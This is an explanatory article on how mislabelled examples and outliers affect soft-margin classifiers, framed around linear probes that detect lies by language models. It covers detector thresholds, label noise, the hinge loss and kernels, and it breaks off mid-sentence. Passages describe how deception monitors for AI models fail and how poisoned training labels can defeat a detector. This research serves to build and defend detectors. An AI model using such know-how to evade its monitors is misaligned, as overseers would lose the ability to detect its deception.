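# Mislabelled Training Data and Outliers in Supervised Detectors: What Soft-Margin Methods Tolerate and What They Do Not

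## What is a supervised detector, and how can its training data be wrong?

A supervised detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples to predict whether an input has a given property. To build a spam filter, for example, developers collect emails, label each one as spam or not spam, and train a program to label new emails the same way. Developers of large language models use detectors to flag harmful requests, and safety researchers are trying to build detectors that flag lies told by the models themselves. Faults in the training examples carry over to the detector. The harm they do depends mostly on the kind of fault and the number of examples, and lie detectors often have few trusted examples.

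Take a concrete case, a linear probe for deception. A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network, the long lists of numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer. A linear probe does nothing with those numbers except add them up with weights. Suppose a researcher collects a hundred responses from a language model, fifty labelled "honest" and fifty "deceptive", and for each response saves the activation vector x at one layer of the network. That vector typically has several thousand entries. The probe consists of a weight for each entry, written together as w, and a constant b, and its score for a response is

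w·x + b.

In an example with only two entries, x = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. A positive score puts the response on the deceptive side and a negative one on the honest side. The decision boundary is the set of points where the score is zero.

Training searches for good values of w and b. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of sabotage and deception by language models, trains its linear probes in a standard way. Each example has a score s and a label y, which is +1 for a falsehood and −1 otherwise. Its penalty is log(1 + e^(−y·s)), which is small when the score and the label agree. For the toy response above, the penalty is about 0.20 if the label is "deceptive" and 1.70 if the label is changed to "honest". Since training minimises the total penalty, the changed label pulls the boundary towards putting that response on the other side, and only ninety-nine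 other examples counteract it. The classical remedy is the soft margin, a way of training that lets some examples violate the boundary's safety zone but adds a penalty when they do.

### Thresholds, false alarms and AUC

A score becomes a decision only when somebody chooses a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that score requests to Google's Gemini models for signs of a planned cyberattack. When a score exceeds the threshold, the system can intervene before the model continues its answer. Probes are appealing because they use activations the model has to compute anyway, so they add almost no computation. The paper's probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same checking.

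With a lower threshold, a detector catches more deceptive responses but also flags more honest ones. The share of deceptive responses that it catches is its true positive rate, or recall. The share of truly negative examples that it flags, here the honest responses, is its false positive rate. Honest responses vastly outnumber deceptive ones in ordinary use, so even a low false positive rate can overwhelm the people who read the alarms. At 1%, ten thousand honest responses a day produce a hundred false alarms. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained three lie detectors and set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a set of everyday responses. The fifty honest responses in the running case are too few for such a setting, since a single false alarm among fifty is already 2%.

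The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) measures how well the scores rank examples, independently of any threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Fifty deceptive and fifty honest responses form 2,500 pairs of one deceptive and one honest response. If the deceptive response has the higher score in 2,250 of them, the AUC is 0.9. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means the detector ranks every pair the wrong way round.

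A detector can have a good AUC and still make poor yes-or-no decisions. When Cooney and colleagues re-implemented a well-known deception probe, published in 2025 by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others, they found that the released code did not set the threshold as the paper described. Correcting the threshold lowered the true positive rate on one test from 96% to 73.2%, though the scores were the same. On models they had trained to hide something, the same kind of probe reached a median AUC of 0.75, but its yes-or-no decisions were right 52% of the time, counting honest and lying cases equally.

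### Where the labels come from

For spam, the labels come from people, who can get them wrong. In their survey of mislabelled data, Benoît Frénay and Michel Verleysen list the causes: the annotator has too little information, makes a mistake, faces a question on which experts disagree, or clicks the wrong button. Nobody can label deception by a language model so directly, because the label depends on what the model "believed", and the text of an answer does not show that. Researchers have therefore used several substitutes for direct labels.

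The most common substitute is the instruction given to the model. Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions and generated two answers to each, one under a prompt calling for honesty and one under a prompt encouraging lying. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knew the truth. Another substitute is a judge model, a second language model that reads each response and grades it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) used one to sort answers that models gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The first author then checked the remaining answers by hand. A third is a rule based on outcomes. In one public dataset, if a model answers a question correctly under several harmless phrasings but wrongly once the user mentions a bioweapon, the wrong answer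 gets the label "lying".

All of these can produce large datasets with little effort. The training sets of the eight published probes that von Klinski and colleagues compared ranged from a single pair of answers to 129,776 responses. Reliably labelled examples are still scarce. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field does not yet have the examples of strategic deception it needs, because calling a response deceptive means making a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, plan for a future with thousands of records of normal behaviour and perhaps one to three verified cases of misbehaviour.

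Their experiments suggest that extra negatives help when positives are scarce. With one to ten positive examples, training on all the available negatives (1,750 for spam, 340 for honesty) raised the average AUC of their five best probes by about 0.05 over training on equal numbers of positives and negatives. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared. Generating extra positives with a language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but performance fell at ten or twenty generated examples per real one, probably because the probes had started to fit the generator's style.

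### Four things that people call noise

"Noise" in this literature covers several different faults, and a cure for one can aggravate another.

An outlier is an example far from the rest of its class, and its label may be correct. If forty-nine of the honest responses are plain sentences and the fiftieth is in verse, the fiftieth may be far from the others in activation space. Deleting it as noise would remove the only evidence in the set that verse can be honest. *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise* (Frénay and Verleysen, 2014) therefore does not count correctly labelled outliers as label noise, though some authors do.

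A label error is an example whose recorded label differs from the truth. For example, a researcher tells a model to lie and the model gives the true answer anyway, but the example is still labelled "deceptive". Similar errors occur with human subjects. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a meta-analysis of lie detection from people's words, reports that truth-tellers may include false details without noticing and that liars borrow from things that really happened to them, so an instruction to lie does not settle what the label should be. Label errors need not be outliers. Frénay and Verleysen point out that a mislabelled example in a region where both classes are equally common looks just like its neighbours, so a search for outliers will miss it.

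Some examples have no settled label. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which the model plays a secret service agent who knows of an incident at a secure facility, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, in a passage full of stage directions about the agent's posture and steady voice. The benchmark's rule labels this answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model took the scene for anything other than a writing exercise. In another case, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it was very hard to convince it otherwise. If the prompt really changed what the model believed, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as its ordinary assistant self, so a flat-earther character who declares the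 Earth flat is lying. Under a definition tied to the character's own beliefs, the same sentence would be honest. More careful annotators would not resolve that disagreement, because the label depends on what the detector is for, and somebody has to choose that.

The last fault is in the input. If a script saves the activation from the wrong word of the response, x is corrupt even though the label is right. Statisticians call this feature noise or attribute noise. Frénay and Verleysen review experiments that found it generally less damaging than label errors. They explain that an example has only one label but many features, so the other features can make up for a bad one.

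### How label errors depend on the example

Frénay and Verleysen sort label errors by what the chance of an error depends on. Let E be 1 when the recorded label is wrong and 0 when it is right.

In the simplest case, which the survey calls "noisy completely at random", E depends on neither the example nor its true class, so every label has the same probability p of being wrong. An annotator who accidentally mislabels six of the hundred responses at random produces errors of this sort, about three in each class. The labels stay informative as long as p is below one half. At one half, they are no more informative than coin flips.

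In the next case, confusingly named "noisy at random", the chance of an error depends only on the true class. In the survey's example, doctors confirm a disease with a biopsy but give healthy controls a cheaper and less reliable test, so wrong labels are more common among the controls. For the probe, suppose a reviewer rereads every response that might be deceptive and labels the rest honest without checking them. Some deceptive responses will then be labelled honest, but few honest ones will be labelled deceptive. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of training sets in which only some of the positives carry a label, calls the extreme version, where all the errors go in one direction, one-sided label noise.

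Two error rates now replace the single p. η₊ is the probability that a truly deceptive response is mislabelled, and η₋ is the same probability for a truly honest one. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the usual condition for learning as η₊ + η₋ < 1, or equivalently 1 − η₊ > η₋. This means a deceptive response must be more likely than an honest one to be labelled "deceptive". Either rate alone may exceed one half. The overall error rate is a poor guide when one class is rare. If a set holds ten deceptive responses and 1,750 honest ones, and only the ten deceptive ones are mislabelled, fewer than 0.6% of the labels are wrong, but the detector has no examples labelled "deceptive" to learn from.

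In the most general case, "noisy not at random", the chance of a labelling error depends on the example itself as well as on its class. Suppose the labelling rule counts every false answer as a lie. The rule works on arithmetic, which the model knows, but on obscure questions of medieval history the model is often mistaken, and the rule labels each sincere mistake "deceptive". If eight of the hundred responses are such mistakes, 8% of all labels are wrong. The local error rate, which is the probability that the label is wrong for one particular kind of example, is 100% for sincere mistakes and zero for everything else. The 8% average does not show this concentration, which is why Frénay and Verleysen recommend looking at the error probability as a function of the example.

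Real errors can be hard to assign to one case or the other. Cooney and colleagues had a second model recheck the bioweapon dataset described above, and it disagreed with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lying" labels. The errors may depend on class, since the rates differ, but they may also depend on the question, since the questions came from a test whose answer key appears to be wrong in many places, and a wrong key makes the labels for those particular questions unreliable.

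The difference matters because a detector can only learn a pattern that shows in its input. Errors of the first two sorts are random label errors, meaning that no feature of the response predicts them within a class. Errors that recur for examples sharing some feature are systematic, and a probe can learn them as if the labels were correct. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) makes a similar practical distinction for crowd-sourced labels, between random slips, which are probably easy to fix, and examples that people find hard to classify.

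The names are not standard. Diochnos calls errors that depend on the example "noisy at random" if they occur by chance, and reserves "noisy not at random" for errors that an adversary chooses. The older division is more useful for building a detector because it separates the errors that a probe can pick up from those it cannot.

### Errors that somebody chooses

Frénay and Verleysen leave deliberate errors out of their survey. Anyone who runs a spam filter has to account for them, because a spammer who controls enough accounts can report his own messages as "not spam" and so add mislabelled examples to the training set. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), written when Bursztein led Google's anti-abuse research, lists such data poisoning as one of three broad kinds of attack on classifiers.

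How much an adversary can do depends on what he controls, and Diochnos distinguishes the cases. If chance decides which examples he may alter, and he can change only their labels, a learner with enough examples can succeed even when he alters nearly half of them. If he can also replace the inputs, no method can guarantee an error below ε once he alters a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples, which is about 4.8% for a 5% error target. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved this using two candidate rules that disagree on only one kind of input, which makes up a share ε of the data. The adversary keeps submitting that input with the wrong label until it appears equally often with each label. The training data then look the same whichever rule is true, so collecting more of them does not help.

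An adversary who can choose which examples to mislabel can do damage by changing labels alone. He picks a region that holds slightly more than a share ε of the examples and flips just over half the labels there, so that most of them are wrong. In Diochnos's worked example, changing little more than ε/2 of all the labels is enough to push a learner that simply minimises its training mistakes past the error limit.

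*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) shows that a few wrong labels can make a classifier fail on one class. In its experiments, 48 training labels, 0.5% of the set, were changed from "truck" to "car" in the data for a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. The classifier then mistook trucks for cars 95.7% of the time. Its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as with clean labels, because trucks made up only about 3% of the examples.

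## How does a soft-margin classifier respond to a mislabelled example or an outlier?

The effect of one wrong label is easy to trace in a support vector machine, because small cases can be solved by hand. Like the probe, it is linear, but it chooses its boundary by distance from the training examples. An older version worked only if some boundary could separate the two classes without error. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) introduced the soft margin, which extends the method to data that no boundary separates.

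### The hard margin

Write f(x) for the score w·x + b, and keep the labels y = +1 and −1. The older version demands that every training example satisfy

y·f(x) ≥ 1,

so positives must score at least 1 and negatives at most −1. The number 1 is a convention. Doubling w and b doubles every score and leaves the boundary where it was, so the method is free to fix the scale by giving the nearest examples scores of exactly 1 and −1.

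The distance from a point to the boundary is the size of its score divided by the length of w, written |w|. The nearest examples are therefore 1/|w| away, and that distance is the margin. A wide margin needs a small w, so training minimises ½|w|² subject to the constraint above. The half and the square only simplify the algebra.

Many boundaries can separate the same training data, and most of them will do badly on new examples. Cortes and Vapnik preferred the boundary with the widest margin because it depends on only a few examples, those on the margin's edge, which they called support vectors. For data that a boundary can separate, the expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. If an average of five out of a hundred training examples are support vectors, the expected error rate is at most 5%.

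This reliance on a few examples becomes a weakness when labels are wrong. A mislabelled example usually lies among examples of its true class, and a hard-margin classifier must still fit a boundary between it and them. The mislabelled example then becomes a support vector, and the correctly labelled examples further from the boundary do not affect the boundary's position. If no boundary can separate the recorded labels, the training problem has no solution.

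### Slack, C and the hinge loss

Cortes and Vapnik gave each example an allowance ξ, its slack, and relaxed the demand to

y·f(x) ≥ 1 − ξ, with ξ ≥ 0.

An example with ξ = 0 is at or beyond the edge of the margin on its own side. If ξ is between 0 and 1, the example is inside the margin but still on the right side of the boundary, and if ξ is above 1 it is on the wrong side.

What they would have liked was a boundary that violates the margin for as few examples as possible and has the widest margin for the rest. They expressed this by raising each ξ to a very small power before adding. Any positive number raised to a tiny power is close to 1, so the sum is almost a count of the violations. But minimising that count is NP-complete in general, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large dataset. So they set the power to 1 and added up the slacks themselves:

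minimise ½|w|² + C·(sum of all ξ).

(The main text of their paper squares the total. The plain sum, which textbooks now teach, is in the appendix.) For given w and b, the smallest slack an example can have is max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), the hinge loss. A positive example with a score of 3 or 1 has a hinge loss of zero. The loss is 0.5 at a score of 0.5, 3 at a score of −2, and 26 at a score of −25.

Measuring the size of violations instead of counting them matters more for outliers than anything else in the soft-margin method. A count adds one unit for each violation, however bad. The hinge loss grows without limit, in proportion to how far the score is from where it should be. Cortes and Vapnik replaced the count with the hinge loss so that computers could solve the problem, but this also made the classifier sensitive to distant errors.

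The number C sets how heavily training penalizes each unit of slack. With a very large C, training accepts almost any narrowing of the margin to avoid violations, and the result approaches the hard margin. With a smaller C, it accepts some violations to get a wider margin. An online textbook chapter by the Stanford NLP Group explains that, in text classification, a boundary that separates the bulk of the documents well may be better than one that also accommodates "a few weird noise documents". Cortes and Vapnik add that even when the training data are perfectly separable, accepting some training errors may give better results on new data.

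Correctly labelled examples can also have positive slack. Cortes and Vapnik trained ten classifiers, one per digit, on 7,300 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. With straight boundaries, each classifier left an average of 34 training digits on the wrong side. With second-degree curves, that number fell to 4, and the error on test digits fell from 12.0% to 4.7%. Most of the violations had come from boundaries that were too simple for the digits, not from wrong labels.

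### What C caps and what it does not

The soft-margin problem has a second form, its dual, which shows how much each training example contributes to the result. Harvey Mudd College's *Soft Margin SVM*, a set of lecture notes, derives it in full. Each constraint gets a multiplier, a non-negative number that is above zero only when the constraint holds with nothing to spare. Call the multiplier for example i's margin constraint αᵢ and the one for ξᵢ ≥ 0 βᵢ. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to w, b and each ξᵢ must vanish, which gives three equations:

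w = sum of αᵢ·yᵢ·xᵢ

sum of αᵢ·yᵢ = 0

αᵢ + βᵢ = C

The first condition makes w a weighted sum of the training examples, each added or subtracted according to its label. A mislabelled example therefore enters the sum with the wrong sign. The second condition requires the positives and the negatives to have the same total weight. The third caps αᵢ at C, because βᵢ cannot be negative. The hard-margin problem has no such cap, and this is the only difference between the two duals.

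An example outside the margin on the side that matches its label has weight α = 0, and deleting it would not change the classifier. An example exactly on the edge of the margin has a weight between 0 and C. Any example inside the margin or on the wrong side has α = C, however far it is past the edge.

A distant outlier can still do more damage than a near one. Each example adds a vector of length α·|x| to w, and C caps α but not |x|. If C = 1, a misclassified example of length 1 adds at most 1 to the length of w, while one of length 25 can add as much as 25.

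A correctly labelled outlier is often harmless under this rule. The honest response in verse has zero weight, and so no effect, if it lies deep on the honest side. If it lies deep on the deceptive side, it has the same effect as a deceptive response mislabelled "honest" at the same place. Training uses only x and y, so it penalises a valuable exception and a labelling error equally.

### A wrong label near the boundary

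Suppose that each response is represented by a single number x. Ten deceptive responses are at +1 and ten honest ones at −1. An annotator has mistakenly labelled an eleventh honest response, at −M, as deceptive. Training minimises ½w² + C·(sum of the 21 hinge losses). Without the mislabelled response, the solution for any C above 0.05 is w = 1 and b = 0, which puts the boundary at 0 with a margin of 1.

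When M = 0.9, the hard-margin classifier must separate the mislabelled response at −0.9 from the honest ones at −1, so it puts the boundary halfway between them, at −0.95. The margin shrinks from 1 to 0.05, w rises to 20 and b to 19. A new honest response at −0.5 now scores 20 × (−0.5) + 19 = 9, far on the deceptive side.

For the soft margin, consider what happens as w grows from zero. Eleven responses have the label "deceptive" and ten have the label "honest", so raising b reduces the total loss until the ten responses at +1 have no loss left. That happens at b = 1 − w. Each response at −1 then has a loss of 2 − 2w, and the mislabelled one has a loss of 1.9w. The total is

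10·(2 − 2w) + 1.9w = 20 − 18.1w, for w from 0 to 1.

At w = 1 the twenty correct responses have no loss and the mislabelled one has 1.9. Above w = 1 the best constant is b = w − 1, which keeps the responses at −1 exactly on the edge of the margin. Only the mislabelled response still has a loss, and it is

2 − 0.1w, for w from 1 to 20.

Raising w reduces the loss by 18.1 per unit up to w = 1 and by only 0.1 per unit after that. It also increases the penalty ½w², at a rate of w per unit. Training therefore raises w for as long as C times the rate of loss reduction exceeds w. It reaches w = 1 if 18.1C ≥ 1, so C must be at least about 0.055. It goes further only if 0.1C > 1, so C must exceed 10. For every C in between, the boundary stays at 0, where it would have been without the wrong label.

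| C | w | b | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.64 | −1.76 |
| 0.06 to 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 9 | −0.9 |
| 200 or more | 20 | 19 | −0.95 |

Between C = 10 and C = 200 the boundary is at −1 + 10/C, so it moves towards the honest responses as C rises. It reaches the mislabelled response at C = 100. At C = 200 the slack falls to zero and the solution is the hard margin. The weight α of the mislabelled response equals C up to 200, which is its weight in the hard-margin solution, and stays at 200 for any larger C.

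The first row of the table shows how a very small C can make the detector fail. At C = 0.02, the penalty on slack is so small that every response labelled "honest" violates the margin. With ten labels on each side, any b between −0.6 and 0.6 would give the same objective value. The eleventh "deceptive" label pushes b up as far as it can go, and the detector flags everything, including all ten honest responses at −1. The Harvey Mudd notes correctly describe a small C as making the boundary reflect the overall distribution of the data, but here that distribution includes one more "deceptive" label than "honest" labels.

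More data would not raise the upper limit of 10 in this example. With a thousand correct responses at each point, the loss above w = 1 would still be 2 − 0.1w, because correct responses on or beyond the edge of the margin add no loss. Real classes are spread out, so some honest responses would cross the boundary and add loss as it moved into their class. The boundary would therefore probably shift less than in this example.

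The safe range for C, from 0.06 to 10, is wide, but it depends on the scale of x. If the same responses were at +10 and −10, with the mislabelled one at −9, a w one tenth as large would produce the same scores, and ½w² would be a hundredth as large. Values of C a hundred times smaller would then give the same results, so the safe range would run from about 0.0006 to 0.1. C = 1, harmless in the original units, would put the boundary where the table has it for C = 100. A value of C that works on one layer's activations can therefore fail on another layer whose activations are larger.

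### A wrong label far from the boundary

If the mislabelled response is at −25 instead, the honest responses at −1 have "deceptive" labels on both sides, so no single boundary can separate the classes and the hard margin has no solution. A response might be that far out because it is very long, because a script saved a corrupt vector, or because it is an odd but clear case of honesty.

The soft margin has a solution, but it is useless. If training keeps w = 1 and b = 0, the twenty correctly labelled responses have no loss, and the mislabelled one scores −25 and has a loss of 26. If training sets w = 0 and b = 1, every response scores 1. The eleven responses labelled "deceptive" then have no loss, and the ten labelled "honest" have a loss of 2 each, for a total of 20. In between, the total loss is 20 + 6w, which is lowest at w = 0. The other term, ½w², is also lowest at w = 0, so for every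 value of C the detector gives all responses the same score and flags them all as deceptive. Its AUC is 0.5.

Keeping the sensible boundary gives a total loss of 1 + M and giving it up gives 20, so the switch comes at M = 19, where the two are equal. For any M between 1 and 19, the boundary stays at 0 as long as C is at least 1/(19 − M), which is about 0.07 for M = 5 and exactly 1 for M = 18. Unlike in the case of M = 0.9, even a very large C does not move the boundary, because any move that reduced the loss of the bad response would add more loss elsewhere. The failure is sudden. With C = 1, the boundary is at 0 for M = 18, but at M = 18.5 it has moved to −1, straight through the honest responses, and from M = 19 there is no boundary.

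When M = 25, the mislabelled response has a dual weight of only 0.77C, which is below the cap of C. Even so, multiplying that weight by 25 gives a contribution of −19.2C to w, which cancels the +19.2C from the twenty correct responses combined.

By the same arithmetic, the switch happens at M = 2n/k − 1 when there are n correct responses in each class and k mislabelled ones at −M. With fifty correct responses in each class, that is M = 99 for one wrong label and M = 19 again for five. Collecting more clean data therefore helps against a fixed number of distant errors, but not if the errors keep the same share of the data. Any share of errors, however small, can ruin the detector if the errors are far enough away.

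A penalty that counted errors would not fail in this way, because keeping the boundary at 0 would leave one error and abandoning it would leave ten, however far the misclassified example was from the boundary. Asimit, Kyriakou and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Classification via Support Vector Machines*, note that critics call the hinge loss "extremely sensitive to outliers" and that capping the loss solves this problem but makes computation harder.

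The probe's logistic penalty, log(1 + e^(−y·s)), does no better here. For a score of −25 and a positive label it is 25, almost the same as the hinge loss. Its result is slightly worse, in fact. At w = 0 the best constant gives every response a probability of 11/21 of being deceptive. Each response then pulls on w in proportion to its x and to how wrong that probability is for its label: 10/21 for the eleven labelled "deceptive" and 11/21 for the ten labelled "honest". The total pull is

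(10·10 + 10·11 − 10·M)/21,

which is negative once M exceeds 21. At M = 25 the probe therefore ends up with a negative w, and it ranks every honest response at −1 above every deceptive response at +1. On those twenty responses its AUC is 0.

A one-dimensional illustration exaggerates the damage from an outlier. With a single feature, the classifier can reduce the loss on the distant response only by flattening or reversing the scores of all the others. With several features, it can also tilt its boundary, and when there are more features than examples, it can often fit a stray point with little change to the other scores.

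### Limiting the size of an example

The damage comes from α·|x|, and C already limits α, so the obvious remedy is to limit |x|. The simplest way is to divide each activation vector by its length, so that every example has length 1. In the one-dimensional example, this moves the response at −25 to −1, where the ten honest responses are. Its loss at the sensible boundary falls from 26 to 2, and the boundary is at 0 for every C above about 0.056.

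Scaling each activation vector to unit length discards its original length. In one dimension, only the sign of x remains. In several thousand dimensions, the vector's direction remains, which is much more information, but a detector trained on scaled vectors would miss a difference between deceptive and honest responses that was mainly in the length of their activations. New responses need the same scaling before the detector scores them.

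Standardising each feature, the more common method, means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This does not solve the problem in the one-dimensional example, because it shifts and rescales the whole axis and leaves the response at −25 just as far out relative to the others. The shift only changes b, and the rescaling is equivalent to using a different C, but no value of C helps at M = 25.

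A kernel can do the limiting instead. The dual problem uses the examples only through their dot products xᵢ·xⱼ, so one can replace the dot product by another function k(xᵢ, xⱼ) and get a classifier that is linear in some transformed space and curved in the original one. Its score is

f(x) = sum of αᵢ·yᵢ·k(xᵢ, x) + b.

In the transformed space, the length of an example is √k(x, x). A kernel is usually called bounded if this length never exceeds some fixed number κ (Dumpert, 2019, *Quantitative Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines*). The plain dot product gives a length of |x|, so it is bounded only if the inputs are limited in size. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ·|x − x′|²), is bounded with κ = 1, because the distance from x to itself is zero and every transformed example therefore has length 1.

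Statisticians have a standard tool for measuring what such limits achieve, the influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced in 1968. Take the distribution P that the data come from, replace a small share ε of it by copies of one point z, retrain, and divide the change in the classifier by ε. The influence function is the limit of that ratio as ε goes to zero:

IF(z) = lim [T((1 − ε)P + ε·δ_z) − T(P)] / ε,

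where T(P) is the classifier trained on P and δ_z is a distribution with all its mass at z. If the influence function is bounded, there is a limit to what a small amount of contamination can do per unit, wherever somebody puts it. If it is unbounded, as with the plain dot product, the effect of a tiny share grows with its distance.

Christmann and Steinwart (2004), in *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, established conditions for such bounds for a family of classifiers that includes the support vector machine and kernel logistic regression. A formula in their later paper on regression, *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (2007), helps explain the result. Only one term in the influence function depends on the contaminating point. It is the slope of the loss at that point multiplied by the transformed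 example, with a fixed matrix-like operator applied to the product. These are the same two factors as α and |x| in the dual. With a Gaussian kernel the second factor is bounded, so the influence function is bounded exactly when the slope of the loss is. The logistic and hinge losses meet this condition, and the slope of the hinge loss is never more than 1 in size. Squared error does not meet it, because its slope grows with the error.

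Dumpert gives the bound on the influence function as 2·κ·L/λ, where L is the steepest slope of the loss and λ is the strength of the penalty on w when the losses are averaged. With n examples, λ equals 1/(2Cn), so for L = 1 the bound is 4·C·n·κ. One example is a share 1/n of the data, so to a first approximation it can change the length of w by at most 4·C·κ. A smaller C or κ lowers this limit, which agrees with the reading of the dual.

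Dumpert's bound holds for smooth losses, but the hinge loss has a corner at a score of 1. Dumpert notes that others have extended the robustness proofs to losses with corners. Christmann and Van Messem (2008), for example, proposed a modified influence function for such losses in *Bouligand Derivatives and Robustness of Support Vector Machines for Regression*. *Support Vector Machines for Additive Models* (2010) restates their main result, that under some conditions this modified function exists and is bounded for two regression losses with corners.

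The guarantee has two limits. The theorems cover classifiers without a separate constant b, but in the example with C = 0.02, one wrong label moved b by a large amount, with all inputs near 1. The theorems also describe only vanishingly small contamination. If six of a detector's hundred training responses are mislabelled, the contamination is 6%, and if those six are all in the same part of the space, their limited contributions can still add up to a wrong answer there.

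### Labels changed on purpose

The most direct evidence on that last point comes from experiments in which researchers choose the most damaging labels to change. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2015), by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, extended work that Battista Biggio and others had begun in 2011. They assumed an attacker who knows the training data and training method completely, can change a fixed number of labels but none of the inputs, and wants to maximise error on new data. Finding the best set of labels to change is NP-hard, so they developed four approximate searches and compared them with three simple strategies: changing labels at random, changing those nearest the boundary, and changing those furthest from it.

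The searches exploit the combined effect of several label changes. Random label changes on opposite sides of the boundary tend to offset each other, as an annotator's random errors do. One of the searches instead finds examples that the classifier gets right with confidence, and changes positive and negative labels in a coordinated pattern so that every change rotates the boundary in the same direction.

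The first experiments used artificial points in a plane, with 200 for training and 800 for testing. Each attack changed 20 training labels, a tenth of the set. In one dataset a parabola separated the classes, and the researchers trained a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel and C = 1, which can follow such a curve. Changing the 20 labels chosen by the most effective attack raised its test error from 2.5% to 21.75%.

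Xiao and colleagues remark that their result with the Gaussian kernel, which is bounded, somewhat contradicts the advice to use bounded kernels for robustness. They explain that bounded kernels protect against extreme inputs, and this attacker cannot change the inputs. That seems right, and it is consistent with the theorems, because each changed label had only a limited effect, but the attacker changed twenty and chose which ones. They add that a curved boundary can make matters worse, since a few changed labels can bend it locally, whereas a straight boundary would have to move as a whole.

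The second set of experiments used five public datasets, with 500 randomly drawn examples for training and 500 for testing. The researchers chose C and γ by cross-validation, training on part of the data and checking on the rest. When 20% of the labels were wrong, the four searches brought the test error close to 50%, the error rate of random guessing. The three simple strategies hardly reached 30% with the same number of changes, so the difference came from which labels were wrong. The pattern was similar for straight and curved boundaries, so the choice of kernel gave no general protection.

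The kernel did matter for one simple strategy, changing the labels furthest from the boundary, which was rather effective against linear machines but had little effect on those with a Gaussian kernel. The one-dimensional example suggests why. In a linear machine, an example's contribution grows with its distance. With a Gaussian kernel, an example contributes less to a point's score the further it is from that point. At γ = 0.5 and C = 1, a wrong label four units away can change the sum in the score by at most e⁻⁸, about 0.0003, while one half a unit away can change it by up to 0.88. A machine with a Gaussian kernel is therefore nearly immune to a distant error, except near the error itself, but vulnerable to a cluster of errors close to where the decisions are difficult.

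An outside attacker would probably do less damage than these figures suggest, since few know the whole training set. But the searches were approximate, so the true worst case for each dataset is at least as bad as the worst case found. The attack is also plausible. Besides spam filters, Xiao and colleagues point to PDFRate, an online tool for detecting malicious PDFs, which could learn from its users' verdicts on the files they submit.

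The five datasets had between 23 and 124 features for 500 training examples. With so few features, a linear machine usually cannot fit every wrong label, so slack is unavoidable. A probe with several thousand features and a hundred responses usually can fit them all, so C has to be small enough to prevent that.

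## What changes when there are far more features than labelled examples?

If a deception probe has 4,000 features and is trained on a hundred labelled responses, it has 4,000 weights with which to satisfy a hundred equations, each requiring a response's score to equal its label of +1 or −1. These equations have a solution for every possible set of labels unless one activation vector is a weighted sum of the others. Karhadkar, George and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Leaky ReLU Networks with Moderate Input Dimension*, note that this exception has probability zero for random data of this kind when there are at least as many features as examples. The probe could therefore fit all hundred labels even if a researcher had assigned them by tossing a coin. Training accuracy thus gives no information about the quality of the labels, and the hard-margin problem always has a solution.

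### Why the usual C does nothing

C caps each example's weight α, which matters only if the weight would otherwise exceed C. With thousands of features, the uncapped weight is easy to work out because two unrelated vectors are almost at right angles. If each activation vector has 4,000 independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1, |x|² is about 4,000. The dot product of two different vectors is typically about √4,000 ≈ 63 in size, or 1.6% of |x|².

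If those dot products were exactly zero, each training example would get its score from its own weight alone. Leaving out the constant b, the score is

f(xᵢ) = sum of αⱼ·yⱼ·(xⱼ·xᵢ) = αᵢ·yᵢ·|xᵢ|².

The hard margin requires y·f(x) = 1, so αᵢ = 1/|xᵢ|², which is about 0.00025 here. The Python library scikit-learn sets C = 1 by default, which caps each αᵢ at about 4,000 times that value. No example uses any slack, so the soft margin gives exactly the hard-margin result. Lowering C has no effect until it reaches about 0.00025.

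The threshold depends on the scale of the activations. Standardising every feature makes |x|² about equal to the number of features, so the threshold stays near 1/4,000. Scaling each vector to length 1 raises the threshold to about 1, where the default begins to matter.

Logistic regression has no sharp threshold, but it behaves much the same way. The weight α on each training example satisfies α = C/(1 + e^(α·|x|²)). With C = 1 and |x|² = 4,000, every training example gets a score of about 6.4 on the side of its label, so the probe assigns 99.8% probability to every training label, including the wrong ones.

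### Random flips as a loss of data

How much do the wrong labels hurt on new responses? A simple model gives numbers. Let t be the true class of a response, +1 for deceptive and −1 for honest, and let

x = t·μ + z,

where μ is a fixed vector and z is noise with 4,000 independent normal entries of variance 1. The two classes are clouds centred at μ and −μ. With |μ| = 3, a detector that knew μ would be right 99.9% of the time, so the whole difficulty lies in finding one direction among 4,000. The recorded label y equals t, except that a share η of the labels, chosen at random, are flipped.

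The mean-difference classifier is the simplest way to estimate the direction. It takes the average of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones. When the two classes have equal numbers, this is the same direction as

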